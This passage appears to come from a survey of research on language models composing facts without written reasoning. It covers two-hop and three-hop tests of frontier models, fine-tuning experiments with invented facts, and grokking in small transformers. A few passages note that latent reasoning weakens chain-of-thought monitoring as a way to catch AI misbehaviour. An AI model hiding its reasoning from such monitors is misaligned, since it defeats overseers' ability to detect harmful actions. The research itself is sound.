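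Greenblatt guarded against shortcuts mainly by making the combinations arbitrary, since few people have a reason to mention Tesla's age and radon together. This is less strict than searching the training text for A and C. The answers also vary enough that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and the same applies to the intermediate values. Greenblatt avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which are so common that a model may treat them as another name for the person, which would remove one of the hops.

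The table gives the models' accuracy when they answer without any written reasoning. "Filler" means that the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. For GPT-4, the table shows the best result from several kinds of prompt.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

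GPT-4 scored no better on three hops than guessing might, and Opus 4 scored only slightly better. Gemini's 34% is far too high to come from giving the same answer every time. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so newer models weren't always better.

These scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On a set of two-hop questions about facts Greenblatt considered more prominent, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, but Gemini dropped from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, so it benefits less from better-known facts.

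A related experiment used two test questions that the AI researcher Leo Gao proposed in January 2023, when he predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one adds the number of faces on a cube to Euler's age at death and asks which element has that atomic number. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts, while Gemini succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it.

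Greenblatt then tested many questions of each kind. These are the results with filler for Gemini and with the question repeated five times for Opus:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two numbers and add them | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Name the element whose atomic number is the sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Both models can almost certainly name the element with atomic number 82, so missing knowledge can't explain such a large drop. A model can retrieve the two numbers in parallel before adding them, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. The year questions in SOCRATES also require a model to find a number and then use it to look up a fact. This could be why they are so hard, although it doesn't rule out the explanations Yang and colleagues propose. Newer models can at least partly overcome the difficulty. Gemini answered some three-hop questions in which it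 had to work out a year, identify that year's prizewinner and then recall when the winner was born.

Retrieving facts in parallel has limits too. Greenblatt asked models to add the answers to several unrelated questions. They did this better than they followed a chain with the same number of facts, but the advantage was smaller than expected.

### Why filler and repetition help

Adding filler, the same numbers after every question, raised Gemini's accuracy on two-hop questions by 14 percentage points and nearly doubled its accuracy on three-hop questions. It also nearly doubled Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions. Repeating the question worked about as well. Neither change gives the model any new information.

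Filler probably helps because a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, computes at every token of its input. Filler gives the model hundreds of extra positions at which to work on the question, and it can use the results when it produces the answer. The extra positions don't allow a longer sequence of dependent steps in an ordinary transformer, because every token passes through the same number of layers and information can't return from a later layer to an earlier one. But they may give the model more chances to retrieve each fact.

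Repeating the question may have another benefit. In "Who won the literature prize in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium?", the prize is mentioned before the information needed to work out the year. When the model processes the question again, it may already have retrieved the atomic number from the first copy.

So a model that fails with a plain prompt may still be able to combine the facts. A prompt with filler still tests reasoning without written steps, because the filler is part of the prompt and the model writes nothing before its answer.

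Opus 4.5 did much better when it didn't have to recall the facts. For each hop, Greenblatt put a table in the prompt listing every possible input and its result, such as each year and its prizewinner. When the question and tables were repeated in the prompt, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. As Greenblatt notes, the model can solve this version by matching strings. The result shows that the model can follow several links without writing them down, but not that it can retrieve those links from its weights one after another.

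Gemini may have used reasoning in some of its answers. Google doesn't let users switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt supplied the start of the model's reply and included 20 example questions with answers in the prompt. Greenblatt sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and marked a response as wrong if it came back with any reasoning. If OpenRouter sometimes failed to pass on the reasoning, Gemini's scores are too high. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to have caused a significant error, and notes that the unusual setup might also have made Gemini perform worse.

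### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handmade prompts. Each model answered 22 prompts 20 times and the other two 50 times, for 540 samples per model. Subramani instructed the models to answer with their first token and not to reason. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample.

Four of the prompts are versions of the same question. They ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The prompt identifies the inventor through an airport that bears their name and serves a capital city, and the versions differ in how they describe the city. The shortest names Belgrade. The longest starts from Albert Einstein's birthplace, goes to the longest river that flows through it, and then to the last national capital downstream on that river.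 Counting the airport's namesake as one step, the chains have three to six steps:

| Starting point | Steps | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops, and Sol two or three, when at least one of the facts is fairly rare. The exact numbers are uncertain, partly because some hop counts in the write-up may be off by one.

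Few capital cities have an airport named after an inventor, so a model could identify the inventor from that clue alone and ignore the river and the birthplace. But if Astra had always taken this shortcut, a longer description of the city wouldn't have made the question harder. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall from 62% to 20% probably isn't.

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. In one, the models had to name the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as a grain. The grain was described as the one used to brew the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in one. Neither model could decode a cipher from a single example.

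These results are informal. Repeating a prompt shows only how consistently a model answers that question, so there are just 24 data points for comparing general ability, and some are versions of the same question. The questions were new, so it is unlikely that either model had seen them in training. But Subramani doesn't report the checks used for SOCRATES, such as removing the start of the chain to see whether the model can still guess the answer.

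### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the finding that Astra can do much more than earlier models without a chain of thought. OpenAI reports that with reasoning switched off, Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" range of tasks, even when it must give a number immediately. The company says it has no current plans to offer this setting to customers, so outside tests depend on instructions and reported token counts.

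The document also includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of immediate answers to competition mathematics problems. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while Sol had the same rate on problems that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's result may be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data.

One possible cause is a change in the model's architecture. In a *Fortune* article about safety experts' concerns over Astra's design, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI used a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same block of layers several times, for part of the model. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's written reasoning readable, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki promised more details later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*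 quotes Pachocki as saying that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

OpenAI hasn't said how much looping contributes to Astra's ability to answer without written steps. In the system card, the company is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It found that this control correlates with the ability to answer without a chain of thought, but it doesn't rule out a role for architecture in that ability. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, links the improvement without written reasoning to better pretraining and doesn't mention looping.

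Subramani suspects that looping helps a lot, perhaps by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model could have the same effect. Comparing Astra and Sol can't isolate the effect of looping because they differ in other ways too. Isolating it would require two models with the same training data and amount of computation, only one of which has loops.

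Developers read models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues and OpenAI both raise the practical concern that this monitoring can reveal less when a model can work out more without writing it down.

### Later tests of Astra

Larger tests confirm that Astra is far ahead of earlier models, but they cover much more than composing facts. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff had introduced a general measure of what models can do without a chain of thought, based on how long people typically need for tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. Across 43 benchmarks, they estimated about three minutes for GPT-5.5, with the figure doubling roughly every year. At that rate, models would have reached about seven minutes by 2028.

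*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, based on 31 of these benchmarks, all of which require only a short answer. The range is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, leaving too few difficult tasks to locate its limit. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This reduced the central estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. One reader objected that Astra might well solve some two-hour tasks, in which case the top of the range is too low.

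On n-hop lookup, the benchmark most relevant to chained facts, GPT-5.5 scored 63%, while Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, including those with ten hops. Astra managed far fewer hops on Subramani's questions. If the prompt contains the links, as the name "lookup" suggests, this gap fits Greenblatt's result with tables, where Opus 4.5 also did much better when it didn't have to recall the facts. Astra did much worse on number puzzles, scoring 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen.

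Filler still helps Astra on some tasks. Using the numbers from 1 to 500 as filler raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. So even Astra's results with plain prompts may underestimate what it can work out before it answers. But on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered its score by about 14 points.

*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test that requires no factual knowledge. Each prompt lists calculations on a few variables, such as "b = b - d", with later steps using the results of earlier ones. The model must immediately give the final value of one variable. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as Sol, and about seven times as many as GPT-4, before its success rate fell to 50%.

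Part of this lead came from shortcuts. On some long problems with only one variable, Astra could predict the final value from statistical patterns without carrying out every step. Multiplication and division make this easier because some results are more likely than others. The author therefore wrote two new versions, one that only swaps values and another that uses addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive or, all of which can produce any value. Every model scored lower on these versions, but Astra still outperformed the others by roughly a factor of three.

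## Facts learned together and facts learned apart

Tests of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra can show that a model combines facts, but not what in its training made this possible. To find out, researchers teach models invented facts, so that they know whether two facts appeared in one document, in separate documents or only in the prompt. They can then compare how often the model connects A to C in each case.

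### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, invented 693 chains of three names. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The names are odd because each had to be a single token for Llama 3.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on these facts, which means that they continued the models' training on a small set of new examples. Two were small open models that had already learned to follow instructions, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. The examples were short questions and answers of two kinds:

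- For 450 chains, the models saw both facts and also the two-hop question, answered once with the intermediate step and once without it. These chains were meant to teach the skill of combining facts.
- For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the two facts, always in separate examples. The two-hop questions about these chains were the test.

Each question came in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 examples in total.

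After training, Llama 3 answered all the one-hop questions correctly and most of the two-hop questions when it could write out the spouse's name first. When it had to name the city immediately, it scored 0%. The other three models also performed at chance.

Accuracy alone could hide partial learning, since a model that always ranked the right city second would also score 0%. So Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability:

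loss = −log p(right city)

They compared this with the loss for cities drawn at random from the other test answers. For Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the two losses were almost the same throughout training, so the models gave the right city about the same probability as a random one. Leaving the two-hop examples out of the training data made no difference to the immediate answers.

Llama 3 8B did better when the facts were presented in other ways. The last row of the table comes from a later version of the study.

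| How the model met the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | 0% |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above 0% |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above 0% |
| One invented, from fine-tuning, and one real, from pretraining | About 20% |

In the same-document condition, one training example is "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Because "Russ" appears before "Showing", the model can learn to link the two names directly. This is the subject-object shortcut that SOCRATES was built to exclude, so a score above zero is poor evidence of composition. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, but also count the result as a success for latent reasoning.

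They tried to make the link harder to learn by separating the two facts. Adding the couple's heights and their love of climbing had little effect. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding ten reduced it to chance, but even then the loss remained lower than for random answers. A direct link could also explain this, because a document about eleven couples connects Russ with eleven cities, and merely favouring those cities over others would lower the model's loss. A better control would count how often the model names Showing and how often it names another city from the same document.

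In the prompt condition, the researchers gave Llama 3 the facts about eleven couples in random order, followed by the question, without fine-tuning it. Picking one of the eleven cities at random would be right 9% of the time, so a score must be well above 9% to be evidence of composition.

### Two remedies that failed

One possible reason the models failed when the facts were in separate documents is that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. A transformer's layers run in a fixed sequence, and the question about Russ requires two lookups, first from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing. If the layers that hold Hay's birthplace come before the layers that retrieve Hay's name, the second lookup can't happen.

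This can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts ended up at random depths, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be near 50%.

They tested the idea anyway by training only the first 12 or so of Llama 3's 32 layers on the marriages and only the next 12 on the birthplaces. Then they trained all the layers on two-hop questions and repeated the cycle once. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also damaged the model's recall of single facts, and since the last stage could change every layer, it might have partly undone the separation of the two kinds of facts.

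The second remedy was to train the model to identify the bridge entity internally. Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, however the model reaches it. The researchers added a second term:

total loss = ordinary loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss is low when the activations after layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes the spouse, identify Hay. The constant c sets the weight of this loss. In one version, the researchers converted the activations into a prediction of the next word and checked whether it was "Hay". In the other, they compared the activations with the model's input vector for "Hay".

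The bridge loss fell to zero on the training chains but stayed high on the test chains, so the model had apparently memorised the bridge entity for each question it had practised and had not learned to look it up. Because the model never had the right bridge entity available on a test question, the experiment could not show whether it would have been able to use it. Balesni and colleagues add that their extra term rewarded the model for finding Hay but not for using Hay in a second lookup.

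The two remedies might also have worked only in combination. Layer 10 can represent Hay only if the model has looked up Russ's marriage by that layer, and nothing in the second experiment made the model store the marriages that early.

The researchers hypothesize that the model represents Hay in two ways that don't match. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce the name as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use the name as an input. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) starts from a similar diagnosis and describes a fine-tuning method that lets new facts compose.

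### From a curse to a set of lessons

The first version of the study called the failure the "Two-Hop Curse" and concluded that language models "lack a general capability for latent two-hop reasoning". As further support, it used real-world questions, such as who founded a certain band's record label. Nine models did much worse on these when they didn't write out the steps, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0% in about half of the question categories. The 0% scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because some categories probably contained just a few questions. Each model answered a sample of 1,500, and a question counted only if the model knew both parts.

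The later version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, expanded this test to 19 models but moved it to an appendix. It also added the partly fictional condition, whose results contradicted the original conclusion.

For this condition, the researchers made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that connect invented people to real things. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on only these facts, so it had to recall the second fact, such as that Martin Odersky created Scala, from its pretraining. They then asked it for the creator of Nadia's favourite language, and for similar attributes, in 63 types of question.

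Llama 3 recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If its correct answers all came from cases where it recalled the real fact, it combined the facts in about 31% (20/65) of the cases where it could have, a compositionality gap of 69%. Khandelwal and Pavlick found gaps of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest, using different questions and only real facts. So Llama 3 may combine a newly taught fact with an old one about as well as it combines two old ones.

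The researchers consider shortcuts impossible in this condition, but at least one of their examples allows one. Nadia Virtanen's assigned country of birth is Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess the country from her name, though not her taste in programming languages. Accuracy varied widely between types of question, so a breakdown that excluded guessable facts would be useful.

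The later version concludes that models can compose facts latently, and that the experimental setup can hide or exaggerate this ability. The first version suggested that the failure could make AI agents easier to oversee through their written reasoning. The later version warns that two-hop trivia may be a poor guide to whether such oversight would be easier, and suggests testing directly whether agents can complete harmful tasks without writing out their reasoning.

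Neither version explains why one real fact makes such a difference. The mismatch hypothesis doesn't obviously predict it, since the model learned "Scala" as an output just as it learned "Hay". Pretraining may have already given Scala a representation that works in both roles, because the training text contained many sentences about it, whereas Hay appeared in only two facts in the test chains.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* offers another possible answer. It estimates how much information models of different sizes can store, and its results support the idea that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without writing the intermediate step, but only once if it can write that step. The model may have stored Scala's creator twice during pretraining but Hay's birthplace only once during fine-tuning.

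The study doesn't test a real first fact with an invented second one, which could help separate these explanations. For example, the model could learn an invented fact about Martin Odersky and then answer a question about the creator of Scala. Because Odersky is familiar, the model should answer correctly if the problem is how models represent unfamiliar bridge entities, but it should fail if it needs two copies of the second fact.

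### What pretraining has to contain

Fine-tuning adds a few facts to an already trained model. To control all the training data, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* instead trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, including a birthday, birth city and university, plus one friend and one enemy.

The people form two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy are in the same group as that person. The training text contains one-hop facts about everyone, in five wordings, and two-hop facts about the first group only. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the second group.

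They tried nine kinds of additional text. The table shows the results for some of them, using a model of 124 million parameters. The percentages are for two-hop questions that the model had not been trained on.

| Additional text about the first group | Example | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford | 2% | 2% |
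| Sentences that omit the friend | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford | 54% | 1% |
| Triples that omit the friend | (Marcus Halloway, friend.birthcity, Ashford) | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples of both kinds | – | 76% | 1% |

Naming the bridge entity doesn't help, even though those sentences spell out the reasoning. When a sentence has just mentioned Delia Crane, the model can predict "Ashford" from what it has learned about her and ignore Marcus. These sentences therefore train only the one-hop step that the model had already learned. The test leaves out her name, and the model has never been trained to predict the answer without it.

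If the sentence omits Delia Crane's name, the model has to complete "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in" with "Ashford", which is exactly what the test requires. It could do so by internally retrieving Delia and then her birthplace, or by memorising a new fact about Marcus.

Memorisation is the more likely explanation, because these sentences state the answers to the test questions. The quarter of the first group kept for testing was left out of fine-tuning only. The pretraining text covered the whole group, and nothing in the description suggests that it left out any two-hop facts. There are 16 such facts per person, and the sentences that omit the friend add about 1,400 tokens per person, enough to state each fact several times. The triples also give the chain its own name, "friend.birthcity", which makes it look like any other attribute of Marcus.

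Some of the study's other figures also fit memorisation:

- In the best condition, the model got 76% of the two-hop questions right overall, but only 60% of those for which it had answered both one-hop questions correctly. If it were composing the facts, knowing both should have helped.
- In a breakdown by attribute for the same condition, it named the right friend only 60% of the time. A model that needed the friend's name could hardly reach 76%, except by guessing. (The study also reports 99% accuracy on one-hop questions overall, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown, so the comparison is tentative.)
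- Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% even for the first group.

The researchers conclude that the extra text creates associations with particular people, not a reusable method of composition. They also conclude that latent composition requires exposure to two-hop contexts in pretraining. The second group's failure is consistent with that requirement. It persisted with a different model design, and models with up to 774 million parameters also failed without the additional text. But if the first group's success is mostly recall, the study contains no clear example of composition to compare with the second group's failure.

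Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is a counterexample to the broadest reading of this claim. She had never appeared in a two-hop sentence, or in any text before fine-tuning, yet Llama 3 could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. That language, Scala, had surely appeared in two-hop sentences during pretraining, so perhaps only the bridge entity needs this exposure. The study of 100,000 people can't test this, because everyone in the second group has a friend in the same group. A test would need a third group of people who are absent from all the two-hop text but have friends in the first group. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also suggests that the second hop is what matters, since its models, trained on artificial tokens, failed whenever the second hop departed from the pattern in training.

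The results for the second group weaken one explanation of the Scala result, that a bridge entity only needs to appear in enough facts. Each person in the second group has eight facts of their own and is, on average, the friend or enemy of two others. The model still couldn't combine these facts, though results from a model this small may not hold for Llama 3.

### Eight rules and 46 million triples

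He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, further trained four pretrained models, two from the T5 family and two from the LLaMA-2 family, on 46 million real facts in the form of Wikidata triples. Each triple was a separate training example, in which the models received the subject and relation and had to produce the object.

They then tested composition with eight rules:

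| First relation | Second relation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth, death, burial or publication (four rules) | Country | Country of birth, death, burial or publication |
| Author or performer (two rules) | Languages spoken, written or signed | Language of the work |
| Father | Father | Grandfather |
| Mother | Mother | Grandmother |

For each rule, they chose 150 cases in which the training triples included both premises but not the conclusion, giving 1,200 cases in total.

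Training on the triples improved the models' answers about the conclusions at first, but memorising more triples eventually brought no further benefit. By the end of training, LLaMA-2 13B scored 81.6% on a sample of the triples it had trained on, and T5-large scored 63.1%. The models improved less on reversed facts, such as naming a man's child after learning who the child's father is.

These results are better than the 0% for Russ and Hay, though the premises appeared in separate examples both times. For the four rules about places, however, the second fact is usually one the models had already learned in pretraining, such as which country Lyon is in. These cases resemble the partly fictional condition, where Llama 3 also had some success.

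Guessing could account for some of the improvement as well. Six of the eight rules end in a country or a language, and a person's name often suggests both. The two rules about grandparents require a particular person, but He and colleagues scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for matching words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the right answer, and recall is the share of the right answer's words that the model gave. If a boy's grandfather is Henry Clarke and the model answers "John Clarke", both are 1/2, so F1 is also 1/2. Since a father's father usually has the same surname as the child, a model could get half the credit by copying the child's surname. The web text used to pretrain the models may also have contained some of the conclusions. Exact-match scores for the grandparents alone would measure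 composition better than the combined score for all eight rules.

### When both facts are in the prompt

Putting both facts in the prompt should make composition easier, because the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights. *Physics of Language Models* tested this with 64 models of 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, trained on one or two trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers, and others were linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory.

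The prompt contains six statements. Three give a person's birth year, such as "Ann was born in 1987". The other three each introduce a new person who was born in the same year as one of the first three people, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The prompt ends with "Bob was born in the year of", and the model has to complete it. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

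Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50%, beat guessing by more than five percentage points. Changing the wording, asking about cities or colleges, and mixing attention with linear layers made no real difference.

There is more than one way to score 50%. Suppose a model follows the link from Bob to Ann in a share s of cases and guesses in the rest:

accuracy = s + (1 − s) ÷ 3

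An accuracy of 50% then gives s = 25%, so the model would be composing the facts in a quarter of cases. But it could also reach 50% without composing anything, by always ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two.

This seems to conflict with the prompt condition in the study by Balesni and colleagues, which they count as a success for a model of the same size, but the underlying ability could be the same. If Llama 3 also followed the link a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed among the eleven cities in its prompt, it would score 0.25 + 0.75/11, or about 32%. That looks like success because the comparison is 0% for facts in separate documents, while 50% looks like near failure because guessing alone would score 33.3%.

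Llama 3 also had advantages over the models in *Physics of Language Models*. It had trained on roughly 15 times as much text and had then learned to follow instructions, while those models were only pretrained. Its question was probably also easier to interpret. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" shows that the first step is to find the spouse, while "Bob was born in the year of" looks like a one-hop question, and the model has to detect that no statement gives Bob's birth year directly.

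Distracting facts in the prompt cause much of the difficulty. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models can follow two linked premises but tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting ones. A three-layer transformer trained on such problems guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Near-random accuracy may therefore mean that a model is still early in its learning, rather than that it has reached a limit.

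*Physics of Language Models* recommends adding simple two-hop examples to pretraining data early, because skills a model lacks after pretraining are hard to add later. This is plausible, but all 64 models were trained without this change, so they don't show how much it would help.

### From small models to frontier models

Small models are useful because researchers can control their training data. Nobody can remove every two-hop sentence about 50,000 real people from Gemini's training text, but it is easy to leave such sentences out when the people are invented and the model trains in a few hours. Results from small models can also predict how larger ones behave. In *Physics of Language Models*, experiments on models with fewer than 100 million parameters correctly predicted several differences between model designs at up to 8 billion parameters, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost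 per run.

Those predictions, however, concerned which design would do better, not what a larger model would be unable to do. Failures at small scale have been a poor guide to the limits of larger models. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* argues that its conclusion would hold for larger models, because scale can't make up for training examples that don't exist. Gemini's success doesn't refute this. Few people have connected Nikola Tesla's age at death with radon, but ordinary text mentions Tesla, the number 86 and radon in many contexts, including sentences that combine several facts. People in the second group never appear in such sentences, which must be rare for the well-known entities in these tests. The researchers acknowledge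 that they don't know whether related facts that naturally occur together in long documents could substitute for explicit two-hop examples.

The situation is more common for facts that a model learns after pretraining, such as the names of a company's new employees and the offices they work in. The controlled experiments are closer to real use here, and all four models, the largest of which was GPT-4o (2024), performed at chance when the two new facts were in separate documents. Repeating the experiment with a model like Astra would show whether the failure comes from how fine-tuning stores facts or from earlier models' limited abilities.

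## Small transformers trained on chains and orderings

One possible reason fine-tuned models struggle to combine two new facts is that a transformer can use a fact only in the layers that store it. To test explanations like this, researchers train small transformers from scratch on artificial tokens, much as Kassner and colleagues did with BERT. This lets researchers choose which facts the model sees only on their own and which it also sees in chains.

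### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a random knowledge graph with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts, for a total of 40,000. A one-hop example gives an entity and a relation, and the model has to produce the object. A two-hop example gives an entity and two relations, such as "Ada, father, spouse", and the model has to produce "Clara" without naming Ada's father, Ben.

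Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, similar to GPT-2, on all 40,000 facts and about 273,600 two-hop examples. The two-hop examples were built only from practised facts, which made up 95% of the total. The other 5% were isolated facts, which appeared in training only on their own. The researchers then tested the model on new combinations of practised facts and on combinations of two isolated facts.

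After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered more than 99% of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had not exceeded 9.2%. It had mostly memorised the two-hop answers. As training continued on the same data, accuracy on the new combinations kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On combinations of isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

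Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 one-hop facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, a total of 313,600 items. A model that combines facts stores each fact at most twice, for a total of at most 80,000 items. The model memorises first, but training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that store less. Over time, the model shifts to combining facts.

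If this is right, more two-hop examples per fact should shorten the delay, because they give the model more to memorise. Wang and colleagues confirmed this. With 18 two-hop examples per practised fact instead of 7.2, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a constant ratio did not have this effect, but stronger weight decay also sped up generalisation.

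Natural data has far fewer two-hop examples per fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a ratio of about 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, and a minimum of about 5.4 for grokking. The ratio was below 0.5 in the artificial text on which BERT failed to learn composition, because each conclusion had two premises of its own. The low ratio may partly explain BERT's failure.

The model must store some facts twice, once in its earlier layers and once in its later ones. Wang and colleagues replaced individual activations with those from a slightly different input and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the layers up to the fifth look up the first fact and store the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The later layers then use the bridge entity to look up the second fact. They need their own copy of the second fact because information can't return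 to the earlier layers. Training doesn't encourage the model to store this copy for an isolated fact, which never appears as a second hop.

### The second hop decides the outcome

Wang and colleagues tested chains with two practised facts or two isolated ones. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added the two mixed cases, which makes four test sets. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses the same four. In their names, I (in-distribution) stands for a practised fact and O (out-of-distribution) for an isolated one. The table shows its results for a standard eight-layer transformer after 3.5 million training steps:

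| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Test-OI | Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| Test-IO | Practised | Isolated | Near 0% |
| Test-OO | Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% |

The model has learned both facts in all four cases. For example, answering "Ada, father, spouse" requires finding Ada's father, Ben, and then Ben's spouse. In Test-OI, the training data included Ada's father only as a single fact, but included Ben's spouse in other chains, such as "Eve, brother, spouse", where Ben is Eve's brother. In Test-IO, the training data included Ada's father in other chains, but Ben's spouse only as a single fact.

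Ye and colleagues showed that a model must see each fact as a second hop in training to use it that way in new chains. They kept certain facts out of second position in all two-hop training examples. The model then failed on new chains with these facts in second position, even when it had used the same facts as first hops. Other chains were unaffected. The more often a fact appeared as a second hop in training, the sooner the model learned to use it as one.

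This pattern fits the fine-tuning results for invented facts. The failure with Russ and Hay resembles Test-OO because both facts were isolated. The partial success with Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language resembles Test-OI because only the first fact was new. If the pattern holds, models should fail when the first fact is familiar and the second is new.

Success on Test-OI also depends on the share of isolated facts in the training data. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to use isolated facts as first hops when they made up 20% of all facts, but not when they made up 50% or 70%. A model trained only on two-hop examples, without one-hop examples, still learned to answer new combinations of practised facts, although it took longer.

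### Finding the bridge entity and using it

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attributes the second-hop failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model completes "Ben, spouse", the lower layers find Clara by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn this result into an output. When it completes "Ada, father, spouse", the lower layers find Ben, and the upper layers have to look up his spouse. Training on the single fact "Ben, spouse, Clara" therefore trains the upper layers to output an answer the lower layers have found, but not to look up a fact about Ben themselves.

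The researchers first tested whether the lower layers represent Ben the same way regardless of which fact leads to him. In a two-hop query that passes through Ben, they replaced his layer-5 activation with one from a one-hop query that also leads to him, such as "Eve, brother". If the model still answers "Clara", the two activations are interchangeable. Early in training, they usually weren't. Replacements from practised facts started to work as accuracy on Test-II rose, and those from isolated facts later, as accuracy on Test-OI rose. So once the lower layers represent Ben consistently, the model no longer needs practice using the first fact in chains.

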